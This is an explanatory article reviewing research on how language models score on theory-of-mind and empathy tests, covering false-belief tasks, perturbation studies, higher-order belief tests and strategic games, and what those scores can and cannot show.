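# What language models' scores on theory-of-mind and empathy tests show about their grasp of human beliefs and feelings

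## What it means to infer another person's beliefs and feelings

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in work on primates, and developmental psychologists then made it central to the study of how children come to understand other people. The psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, writers have since used the word for sharing another person's feeling, working out what the feeling is, and caring about it.

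Many large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, score well on theory-of-mind and empathy tests, but researchers disagree about what the scores show, partly because they use the same words to mean different things. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out that "the model has theory of mind" can mean that it gives the answers people give, or that it arrives at them by the kind of computation people use. As an analogy, they describe a lookup table of products, which gives the same answers as a person who can multiply, as long as the table covers the question.

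### One conversation, several abilities

Ana loses her job. Her friend Ben asks how she is, and she says, "I'm fine."

Ben has heard from one of Ana's colleagues that the company closed her whole department. Ana has not heard this and believes her manager singled her out for dismissal. Ben expects her to avoid the manager at a party next week. He uses theory of mind to predict this, setting aside what he knows and reasoning from what she believes. Psychologists test this ability in children with the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something untrue. To answer correctly, the child has to go by the character's belief rather than the facts.

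Ben also tries to work out what Ana feels and why, which is cognitive empathy. He reasons that most people who lose a job worry about money, and that people who say "I'm fine" that quickly often are not. He concludes that she is frightened and ashamed. He can do this without imagining being Ana. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who knows what depression is and concludes that a person diagnosed with it feels sad has exercised cognitive empathy. The label may be misleading, according to the entry, because "empathy" suggests knowing from the inside how things are for someone.

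Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling, as when Ben's chest tightens as she talks. Philosophers usually also require Ben to be aware that his distress is about her situation. Otherwise he has only caught a mood, as people catch panic in a crowd. Some writers use "empathy" only for the combination of taking another person's perspective and sharing the feeling, as *Empathy Skills and Habits* does. A written answer cannot establish whether whatever produced it felt anything, so the tests that researchers give to language models provide evidence about the other abilities but not about affective empathy.

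Ben then says, "That sounds so hard. I'm here, whatever you need." Ana finds this kind, and so would a stranger who read the exchange. Perceived empathy is how empathetic a reply seems to a rater or recipient, regardless of what produced it.

That night Ana writes in her diary that she mostly feels relief. She had disliked the job for two years, and "I'm fine" was close to the truth. Ben was right about what she believed, but his guess about her feelings, though sensible, was wrong. His empathic accuracy, meaning how closely his inference about her feelings matches what she reports, was therefore poor, even though his own distress was real and his reply was well received. A blunter friend might have guessed correctly and said, "You hated that place, I bet you slept well," while feeling nothing in particular and striking the stranger as cold.

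Accurately inferring someone's thoughts also doesn't require kindness, since a person can use what they infer to help someone or to take their money. For this reason, Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, object to the word "empathic" in "empathic accuracy". Researchers also disagree about how to classify the skill. *Empathic Accuracy in Clinical Populations*, a review, notes that some authors class it as cognitive empathy, some consider it partly affective, and some treat it as a product of both. The dispute matters little for a language model's score, which measures only how well the model's inference matches the person's own report.

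### Whose word settles what a person felt

Ana is the experiencer, the person who lived through the event and rated her own feelings. Ben is an observer, someone who judges her feelings from the outside. A stranger who reads a paragraph about Ana's week is also an observer, and in this sense so is a language model given the same paragraph. Psychologists who study empathic accuracy usually call the experiencer the target and the observer the perceiver.

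Researchers usually check an inference about someone's thoughts or feelings against that person's own report. They can check a judgement of someone's personality by asking the person's friends or using other measures. But Hodges and colleagues argue that passing thoughts and feelings are subjective, so the standard more or less has to come from the person who has them. Although people do misreport their own feelings, nobody else is better placed to supply a standard.

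The psychologist William Ickes developed a procedure for testing how accurately people infer another person's thoughts and feelings. Researchers film a person in conversation, then play the film back to her, stopping at certain points so she can report what she was thinking and feeling. Observers watch the same film and write down their best guess at each stop. Independent coders then compare each guess with her report and grade the match on a three- or four-point scale. In a narrower method, the person turns a dial to show how good or bad she felt from moment to moment, observers turn a dial to show how they think she felt, and the researchers compare the two sets of numbers.

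An observer's guesses about a person's feelings can be compared with that person's own ratings by how closely the two rise and fall together or by how far apart they are, and these measures can disagree. Suppose Ana rates her feelings at three moments as 3, 5 and 4 on a nine-point scale, and Ben guesses 5, 7 and 6. His guesses correlate perfectly with her ratings, but each is two points too high. Another observer who guesses 4 every time is off by less than one point on average but misses every change in her ratings. A claim that a person or system is "accurate about feelings" is incomplete unless it specifies which measure was used.

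In a false-belief story, the writer decides what the character saw, and the correct answer about the character's belief follows from that. But nobody experiences an invented character's feelings, so there is no real experience to check an answer against. When a test item describes a fictional woman who loses her job and asks how she feels, the answer key can only come from the test's writer or from what most observers would say. A high score on such a test can therefore show agreement with those judgments, but not accuracy about what someone felt.

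### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the stages of training that give the model this ability. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet. In the next stage, instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests with suitable responses, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise just continue the text. Many developers then have human raters label the model's outputs, and train it to produce the preferred kind more often. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out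 intermediate steps before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to good results.

### Three explanations of a high score

Suppose a model correctly predicts that Ana will avoid her manager and that she feels relieved, and writes her a reply she likes. Each success has more than one possible explanation. The model may represent what Ana believes or feels, or it may have learned what typically happens in such situations or how good answers sound. A model can succeed in different ways on different tests, so each test needs its own evidence.

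#### The model represents the person's state

On this explanation, something in the model's processing represents what Ana believes separately from what is true, and the answer depends on it. A common objection is that a system trained to predict the next token could not contain such a representation. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple objective does not imply simple processing. They point out that evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that guard territory and form friendships. Their reply shows only that the explanation is possible. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) treat this as an empirical question and ask how much sensitivity to other people's beliefs a learner can pick up from the statistics of language alone. An answer would also bear on people, since one theory holds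 that children's reasoning about minds develops partly through exposure to language.

Evidence that a model infers a person's beliefs would be answers that change with what the person knows and with nothing else. The model's prediction about the party should change if the story is edited so that Ana reads the announcement about the department, but not if only the colour of the envelope changes. Its answers to other questions, such as whom she will blame and what she would be surprised to learn, should reflect the same belief. Stronger evidence would come from inside the network, if researchers found a pattern of activity that differs according to what Ana believes, altered it, and saw the answers change to match.

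Answers that stay the same when Ana's knowledge changes would be evidence against the model's grasp of beliefs. But Hu and colleagues warn that a model can fail an item for other reasons. An item in which a character's belief depends on whether she can see through a plastic bag partly tests knowledge about plastic, and one with a longer story and more people partly tests the ability to keep track of a long story. Researchers need to check that the model can handle the extra demand when no belief is involved before they count a failure as evidence about its grasp of beliefs. They also need to give the same item to people, who may find it harder than its author expected.

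#### The model has learned regularities about typical situations

Hu and colleagues give an example in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. Asked where Anne will look, a model should answer "the kitchen". But forks are usually kept in kitchens, so a model could answer correctly without considering what Anne believes.

Familiarity with the tests is an extreme version of the same thing. Published stories end up in training text, and companies that run closed models can keep updating those models after researchers publish a failure, so a later success may show only that the model was trained on the item. Using unpublished stories guards against models copying old items but does nothing about the forks.

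Psychologists worried about this with human test-takers long before anyone did with models. Quesque and Rossetti, in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most of them do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) applies their two criteria for a valid test to language models. The test must require the participant to distinguish the other person's mental state from the participant's own knowledge of the world, and it must rule out simpler processes, such as word association, as the source of correct answers. The fork story meets only the first criterion.

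For beliefs, stories can show fairly clearly whether a model infers what a character thinks or relies on typical situations. A model that relies on typical situations should do well when the character's belief matches what is usual and badly when it doesn't. For example, if Anne keeps her fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen without her knowing, Anne will still believe it is in the bedroom, but the model should tend to answer that she thinks it is in the kitchen. Equal success on both kinds of story would count against the idea that the model relies on typical situations.

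Feelings are a harder case, because relying on regularities, as Ben did, is a legitimate way to infer them. But someone who relies on them can score well without paying any attention to the individual. In 1949 Dymond proposed to measure empathy by having two people rate themselves and each other on six traits, such as self-confidence, and then guess each other's ratings. Cronbach replied in 1955 that a good score might reflect only an accurate picture of people in general, which he called the "generalized other". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* gives the example of someone who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident. If the stereotype is true, this person will score well on Harvard graduates without learning anything about them as individuals.

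So the test for feelings needs a baseline that gives everyone the typical answer. A model that does no better than this baseline, or that makes the same prediction for two people who reacted differently to the same event, has shown only knowledge of people in general. A model that reads about Ana's two bad years and predicts her relief has shown more than that, though it still seems to have used a regularity, that people who dislike their jobs are often glad to leave them. The same applies to Ben. Hodges and colleagues describe human inference about thoughts and feelings as partly a construction from what we know about people in general and about people like this one. With feelings, the difference between representing a person's state and knowing what is typical depends on how much the prediction takes into account about that particular person.

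#### The model has learned how good answers sound

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, turned its users' sentences into questions a therapist might ask. It had no representation of the person typing. Weizenbaum later recalled that users, including his secretary, treated it as though it had an inner life. Riehm (2026), in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, cautions that this is Weizenbaum's own recollection, not an observational record.

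Riehm's theoretical paper distinguishes felt understanding, a person's sense that someone grasps their inner state, from demonstrated understanding, which consists of statements about that state that the person could check and reject. "You are someone who needs honesty" is true of nearly anyone, but "You're relieved, and a bit embarrassed to be relieved" could easily be wrong about Ana, so her confirming it is some evidence that the speaker understands her.

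Today's models are far more capable than ELIZA, but their training gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. A rater can judge how a reply reads without being able to check it against what the sender felt, and training on such judgements would favour replies that read well. If that is the source of a high empathy rating, the rating should barely change when researchers pair a reply to Ana's message with a message from someone who lost a job and is desperate. High ratings for replies that the sender calls mistaken would also support the explanation. It would be less plausible if ratings depended on specific claims about the sender and the sender, asked separately, confirmed those claims.

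A false-belief question with a one-word answer leaves almost no room for tone, so this explanation applies mainly to written replies. Multiple-choice tests fall between the two. Hu and colleagues note that the correct option may share more words with the question than the other options do, so a model can pick it by its wording. Researchers can check for this by rewording the options and rerunning the test.

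## False-belief tests and the scores of language models

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. Maxi then comes back wanting the chocolate. The experimenter asked each child where Maxi would look for it.

Psychologists call this design unexpected transfer, and the Sally–Anne test is a later version of it. The child knows that the mother moved the chocolate, and will choose the wrong cupboard if they answer from that knowledge. But the right answer is also the first hiding place in the story, so a child who always named the first place would pass.

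Perner, Wimmer and Susan Leekam devised the other classic design, unexpected contents. The experimenter shows the child that a candy box holds something else, then asks what a person who hasn't looked inside would think it contains. *ToMChallenges* (2023), a set of test stories for language models, describes a version with crayons in the box. Younger children often answer "crayons" and older children answer "candies". The other person has never handled the contents, so the child can't answer by remembering where that person left something, and has to work out the belief from what the person can see. But a child could also pass by repeating the label on the box.

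A child who assumes that people in these stories are always wrong would also pass both tests. Researchers guard against this with a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character knows the facts.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covered 58 papers and found that most of the work on language models also used false-belief stories, mainly to test OpenAI's GPT models.

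### Forty new tasks and eleven models

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started much of the argument about these scores with a preprint he posted in February 2023. He revised the tests twice after reviewers criticised them, and the journal PNAS published the final version of the paper in October 2024. The details here come from the revised preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023).

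A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 20 stories of each design. In one, a bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes a sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, which checks whether it has followed the story. It also completes a sentence in which Sam tells a friend over the phone what is in the bag she has found, which shows what the model predicts she believes. The story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, so a model can't succeed by picking the more frequent word.

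Each story came with three true-belief controls. In Sam's, she looks inside the bag before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin phones and tells her what the bag contains. In those for the transfer stories, the character sees the object moved, hears about the move afterwards, or comes back to find the object where it was. Kosinski then swapped the two items, or the two locations, in all four versions. Each task therefore had eight stories and sixteen completions, and a model solved it only by getting all sixteen right.

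GPT-4 solved the popcorn task. When Kosinski ran the original story 1,000 times, GPT-4 completed the phone call with "chocolate" every time. When Sam looked inside first, it correctly said "popcorn" in 88.5% of runs but still said "chocolate" in the rest. The test scores don't show this variation because Kosinski used a setting at which the model almost always gives its most probable answer. He also gave GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time. It completed the phone call with "popcorn" until the label appeared, then became more likely to say "chocolate", which became certain once the story said that Sam doesn't look inside. This is some evidence that GPT-4's answers followed what Sam could know.

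GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of GPT-3 solved no tasks. The January 2022 version of the largest GPT-3 model solved 5% of them. Its November 2022 version and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5-turbo each solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% (95% confidence interval, 66% to 84%). It did better on unexpected-contents tasks (90%) than on unexpected-transfer tasks (60%).

GPT-4 may have been only modestly more accurate on each completion than the models before it, even though the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 75%. A task counts as solved only if all 16 completions are right, which magnifies small differences in accuracy. If mistakes fall at random, a model that gets 90% of completions right will solve about 19% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶), while a model that gets 98% right will solve about 72%.

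When Kosinski added the true-belief controls, the score of the November 2022 model fell from 60% to 20%. This could have happened even if the model had no habit of assuming that the character was always wrong. By the same arithmetic, a model without that habit that gets each completion right 90% of the time would solve about 66% of tasks with four completions and 19% of tasks with sixteen. GPT-4's high score after the controls is better evidence than the older model's fall, because no single habit of answering would get all sixteen completions right.

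The comparison with children comes from a meta-analysis of 178 studies, in which six-year-olds' average score was about the same as GPT-4's. GPT-4's 75% is the share of tasks on which it made no mistakes, while studies of children usually score more leniently, as Kosinski points out. In that respect, the comparison understates GPT-4's performance. It also doesn't show whether GPT-4 resembles a six-year-old in any other way.

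### Irony, hints and faux pas

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a wider set of tests. Cristina Becchio, a co-author, told IEEE Spectrum that the whole team had been convinced the models would fail. During 2023 they gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. About 50 people took each test, and follow-up experiments brought the human sample to 1,907.

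People and models both got nearly everything right on the false-belief test, but Strachan and colleagues doubt that this was the same achievement for both. A person has to set aside what they know to answer from the character's point of view. If a model has no point of view of its own, that part of the task may not be difficult for it. The comparison with six-year-olds therefore also needs caution, since young children may struggle with the test because they find it hard to hold back their own knowledge.

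GPT-4 scored higher than people on tests of recognising irony, working out what someone wants from a hint, and explaining why characters say things that are misleading or not literally true (the "strange stories" test). GPT-3.5 matched people on hints and strange stories but did worse on irony, and LLaMA2-70B scored lower than people on all three.

The ranking reversed on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The scored question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct is that she did not. GPT-4 scored well below people on this test and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right, while LLaMA2-70B was nearly perfect and outscored the human sample.

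The GPT models correctly answered that someone in Jill's position would be hurt. They lost marks because they usually answered that the story didn't specify whether the speaker knew. They claimed that the speaker did know in only two of 349 answers. Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons: the models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew, they might produce the right explanation without ranking it above the others, or they might rank it as the most likely but still not commit to it.

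To find out, the researchers changed the question and asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 now answered correctly every time, which suggests that it had been avoiding a definite answer. But a model that always answered that the speaker didn't know would also have scored perfectly, because that is the correct answer in every one of these stories.

The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did know, or neither. GPT-4's answers moved in the right direction in both cases, as did those of 900 people. LLaMA2-70B answered the same way whether the remark suggested knowledge or nothing, and it claimed that someone had said something offensive in every story. Its near-perfect score on the original test seems to have come largely from a bias towards that kind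 of answer.

Both scores on the original test were therefore misleading, GPT-4's because it was too low and LLaMA2-70B's because it was too high. GPT-4's original answer may not even have been a mistake, since the story doesn't say what Lisa knew. People fill that gap more readily than GPT-4 does. In the versions that gave no clue either way, GPT-4 said it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 answers, while people said so in 28 of 303. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop the model from making things up also made it cautious here, but they could not inspect its training. They also didn't build such variants for hints and strange stories, so the tests on which GPT-4 outscored people have been checked less thoroughly than the one on which it scored lower.

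### Beliefs about beliefs

Most adults can also follow a belief about another belief, such as "Ana thinks that Ben thinks she is upset". In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), from Google and elsewhere, tested how deep this nesting can go before models fail. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with 3 to 5 characters, and asked whether statements about the stories were true or false. They published the paper in January 2026 but ran the models between February 2023 and January 2024.

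In this test, the reader's own state of mind counts as the first order, so an ordinary false-belief question is order 2 and "A thinks that B thinks" is order 3. The statements about minds went up to order 6. Another set of statements, matched in length, covered plain facts from the stories. The percentages below are for the statements about minds, where guessing would give 50%. Flan-PaLM is a Google model.

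| Order | GPT-3.5 | Flan-PaLM | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 52 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 57 | 79 | 73 | 82 |
| 5 | 59 | 77 | 82 | 98 |
| 6 | 41 | 71 | 93 | 82 |
| All | 52 | 84 | 89 | 90 |

The adult column is based on more than 29,000 people in the UK, who each judged one statement. Street and colleagues used the majority answer to each statement. A majority is usually right more often than a single member, so matching it is harder than matching a typical adult.

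The paper concludes that GPT-4 outdid adults at order 6, but its own test found no significant difference there. Each order had only 14 different statements, each presented in four ways. The clear difference was at order 5, where people did better than GPT-4. People also did much better at order 5 than at order 4, which is hard to explain if each extra layer makes the task harder. The researchers speculate that a different mental process takes over at order 5. With so few statements, the ones at order 4 may just have happened to be harder, although the researchers looked for a flaw in them and found none.

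The study also included PaLM, which is the same size as Flan-PaLM but has had no instruction tuning. PaLM got 59% of the statements about minds right, and Flan-PaLM got 84%. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10 on nested beliefs and non-literal language. According to Hu and colleagues, instruction-tuned models could outperform the children, and Street and colleagues add that no model without instruction tuning reached the children's level. One proposed explanation is that instruction tuning rewards cooperative communication, and that a model learns to take the other person's perspective as a by-product.

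PaLM's other answers suggest that it scored low because it couldn't reliably answer true-or-false questions about anything. It got 60% of plain facts right, no better than it did on statements about minds. It also answered "true" 73% of the time when the question put "true" first, but 47% of the time when "false" came first. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about its grasp of minds. Instruction tuning may have helped Flan-PaLM mostly by fixing this general problem with true-or-false questions. GPT-4, by contrast, got more facts right (94%) than statements about minds (89%), and people showed a similar gap.

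### New stories, familiar patterns

Keller and Eisenmann report that critics of the five-test study suspected that GPT-4 had memorised the answers in training, because most of the items came from published tests.

To guard against models having memorised the published tests, Strachan and colleagues wrote new items with the same logic for each test, and GPT-4 did no worse on them. Street and colleagues wrote all of their stories from scratch. Kosinski's assistant wrote his tasks in August 2021, and Kosinski says the models learned from text collected before September of that year. He also argues that a model would have to adapt a memorised solution to fit the controls and the reversed versions. Keller and Eisenmann cite another new set of tests, by Chen and colleagues, on which GPT-4 did well but scored about 10 percentage points below people. So GPT-4 can't have got its scores simply by reciting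 old answers. It is harder to rule this out for later models, which may have trained on Kosinski's tasks because he has put them online.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter published in PNAS in July 2025, Pang, Pang and colleagues replied to Kosinski that changing the names and objects in a story leaves its familiar structure intact. Because people, who have a theory of mind, wrote the training text and rated the models' outputs, a model might pick up patterns that lead to the right answer without tracking anyone's beliefs. Pang and colleagues don't deny that models could have a theory of mind, but they ask for tests with radically different patterns and for several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion, as researchers already demand before they credit an animal with the ability.

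Kosinski thinks theory of mind may develop in a model because its training text is full of people with differing beliefs, much as children seem to learn it from stories and family conversation. On this view, a model could have learned from patterns and still have the ability. Forty tasks built on two designs can't show how far that learning extends beyond the kinds of story it came from, which is the more important question. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, a paper on word statistics, describes a way to study the same question in people by checking how much of their success on false-belief stories could be explained by the predictability of the words.

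Pang and colleagues also argue that the sudden jump in scores makes it likely that developers trained or engineered the newer models to solve these tasks. This is the letter's weakest argument, since all-or-nothing scoring can turn a small improvement into a large jump. They propose checking it with altered stories, such as one in which the container is transparent and the character can see what is inside. A model trained on the tasks should wrongly attribute a false belief to that character. The models of the time did often fail on altered stories like this. But Kosinski had already offered another explanation for such failures, comparing them to those of disadvantaged children who got an intelligence-test question wrong because they didn't know the word "regatta". A wrong answer about a transparent container could therefore come from training on the tasks or from a failure to understand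 transparency.

Kosinski and Pang's team are also partly answering different questions. Kosinski says he doesn't aim to settle whether AI should be credited with human mental abilities. He argues that a machine that behaves as if it had theory of mind matters in practice either way. Pang's team wants to know what produces the behaviour.

### Newer models

Reasoning models do better on theory-of-mind tests than earlier models did. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concluded that these gains probably come from finding the correct solution more reliably, rather than from a new way of reasoning about minds. If so, higher scores on the old stories would not answer Pang and colleagues' objection.

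Games come closer to the radically different tests called for in the letter. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, published by Sohail, Zhong and colleagues in August 2026, reports on two games, using data from August to October 2025. Mentalization, a term close in meaning to theory of mind, here means inferring others' beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices. The newest model in the study was the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

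In each of the inspection game's 150 rounds, the player, an employee, decides whether to work or shirk while an employer simultaneously decides whether to inspect. The employer is a computer program that adapts to what the player seems to expect, so a good player has to predict the employer's choices and consider how the employer will react to the player's own. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, which did not differ significantly from the score of 67 people. GPT-4.1 (18.5), DeepSeek (18.0) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (14.2) did worse than people.

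The researchers then had those three models predict the employer's choice before each move. Their scores rose to 27.8, 25.1 and 22.4, which put GPT-4.1 level with people. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned far more than before. Groups of players that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more. The prompt may therefore have helped DeepSeek and Gemini by making them less predictable, without giving them a better idea of what the employer would do.

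The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with meaningless letters replacing the three words because models have biases about those words. Players faced each of three opponents for 40 rounds. The simplest opponent did not reason about the player, and the most sophisticated reasoned about what the player expected of it. GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to each opponent and did better than the human participants. The people had at most three seconds to make each choice, whereas GPT-5 could reason before every move, so the result doesn't show that it would do better than people who had time to think.

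## Small changes to the stories and why they lower scores

A language model had already failed a test story with a transparent container two years before Pang and colleagues asked for such stories in their letter. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took stories that GPT-3.5 had passed in the first version of Kosinski's study and changed a few details in each. These small changes, called perturbations, either change the correct answer or leave it the same, for a reason a person sees at once.

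### A bag that Sam can see into

In Kosinski's original story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but doesn't see inside, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

Ullman then changed the story so that the bag is made of transparent plastic and you can see what is inside. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the correct answer is "popcorn". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

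He also had the model complete "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating". It gave a higher probability to "popcorn" (58%) than to "chocolate" (36%), which doesn't fit its first answer. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate" for this prompt too. Ullman traced the difference to an accidental double space in the story, which had made "chocolate" the more likely word. A double space can't change what Sam believes, so at least one of the model's answers was based on something other than her situation.

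His other seven changes to the stories produced the same kind of error. The last four rows of the table come from a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The first percentage is for a sentence about what the character believes, and the second is for a sentence about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look.

| Change to the story | Correct answer | GPT-3.5's answer | Belief | Eating or looking |
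|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam can't read | Not chocolate | Chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The box is clear plastic, and a glass chest replaces the basket | Box | Chest | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | Box | Basket | 97% | 74% |
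| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | Box | Basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket | 99% | 54% |

Every error matches the answer to the unaltered story. GPT-3.5 still got the transparent-container story wrong when John looked carefully around the room. It also failed when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box. The question about Mark is the most informative because it adds almost nothing to the story. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should look for it there. Ullman suggests that a model trained on many Sally–Anne stories may have learned that people in them look where the object isn't.

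Some items are better tests than others. If Sam can't read the label or see into the bag, she has no reason to expect either food, so neither correctly completes the sentence. Ullman also grants that the mistake about the cat on the basket might come from a poor grasp of the scene or of the words "in" and "on".

### The same changes on a larger set

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied these perturbations to many more stories. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. The researchers wrote 183 questions on 40 stories. They kept Kosinski's false-belief stories, added the true-belief controls that his first version lacked, and wrote up to four of Ullman's perturbations for each story. They tested 15 models, including GPT-3.5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4,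 on these questions and five other sets of social-reasoning questions.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% of questions about mislabelled transparent containers correctly. Choosing at random between the label and the contents would give about 50%, so the models were usually choosing the label rather than guessing.

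Pang and colleagues point out that a story can keep its familiar structure when its objects change. Shapira and colleagues had already illustrated this with a bottle of beer labeled "wine" and a hard drive of audio files labeled "video files". In both stories, a character reads a label that misstates the contents. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models had some theory-of-mind abilities but relied on shallow rules of thumb, which altered stories exposed.

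### How much a failure should count

Ullman expected the objection that a few failures shouldn't cancel a long list of successes. He asks readers to imagine a machine that gets 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be a mistake to average the results and credit the machine with more than 99% success at multiplication. A memorised table would produce this pattern, but a general method would also work for larger numbers.

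But many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. The argument works only if someone who has the ability would pass the harder item, and Ullman did not test his stories on people. Strachan and colleagues tested such changes on 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as in the earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the changes. The researchers couldn't tell whether people and models had followed the familiar script or had overlooked physical facts such as transparency. People may also have assumed that the label mattered, because a storyteller wouldn't normally mention that Sam reads it if she can already see the popcorn.

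How much a model's failure on an altered story counts depends on how people do on the same story. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that merely follows the familiar script gets an altered story wrong 95% of the time. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the model is following the script by about 48 (0.95 ÷ 0.02) if someone who tracks beliefs would get the story wrong 2% of the time, but by only 2.4 if that person would get it wrong 40% of the time. Correct answers to the original stories hardly change the odds, however many there are, because script-following and belief tracking both produce them, so Ullman is right that easy successes shouldn't outweigh failures.

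By the same reasoning, correct answers to altered stories should count in a model's favour, because a model that was following a script would seldom give them. Ullman anticipated that later models might pass his stories and argued that one could still deny that they have theory of mind. One of his reasons is that altered stories become training data once they are published. A model could then learn to handle more and more special cases without learning the general principle, so he chose not to publish a systematic set of variations. This is a good reason to test models on new stories.

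His other reason is that people judge minds by both behaviour and what produces it. For example, it isn't rude to ignore a recording that says "have a nice day" when a motion detector triggers it. But if failures count against a model and successes never count for it, no set of answers could support the claim that it tracks beliefs, and only evidence about how it arrives at its answers could settle the question.

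A model can also answer wrongly because it fails at a step that has little to do with beliefs, as Ullman himself later warned in a paper with Hu and Sosa.

### Finding the missing step

A model has to make several inferences to answer a transparent-container question. In one story that Pi and colleagues used, Anna is delighted to find a container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. Before it can conclude that she is delighted about the ice cream, it has to infer that the contents are visible, that Anna looks at the container when she reads the label, and that she recognises the ice cream.

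The researchers' method, SCALPEL, adds one of these inferences to the story and changes almost nothing else. If the score rises, the model had probably been failing to make that inference itself. The researchers tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 14 scenarios, asking each question 20 times.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
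| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She then looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She then looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She then looks and "visualizes" what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

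Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognises what is inside raised GPT-4's score to about 90%.

The last two rows are controls that the researchers added after seeing this result. One tests whether GPT-4 improved only because the sentence about recognising the contents makes the story longer and puts more words between the label and the question. When that sentence said instead that Anna recognised the label, the score was only 27%. The other control tests whether any mention of Anna's mind would help. The version with "visualizes" raised the score, but only to 56%.

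Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it, but their experiment doesn't quite isolate that step. A story that says Anna recognises what is inside also removes the need to work out that the contents are visible. GPT-4 might have needed help with both steps, in which case explaining transparency alone would have changed nothing. A story saying both that anyone can see inside and that Anna looks would have helped to separate the two, but the researchers didn't test one.

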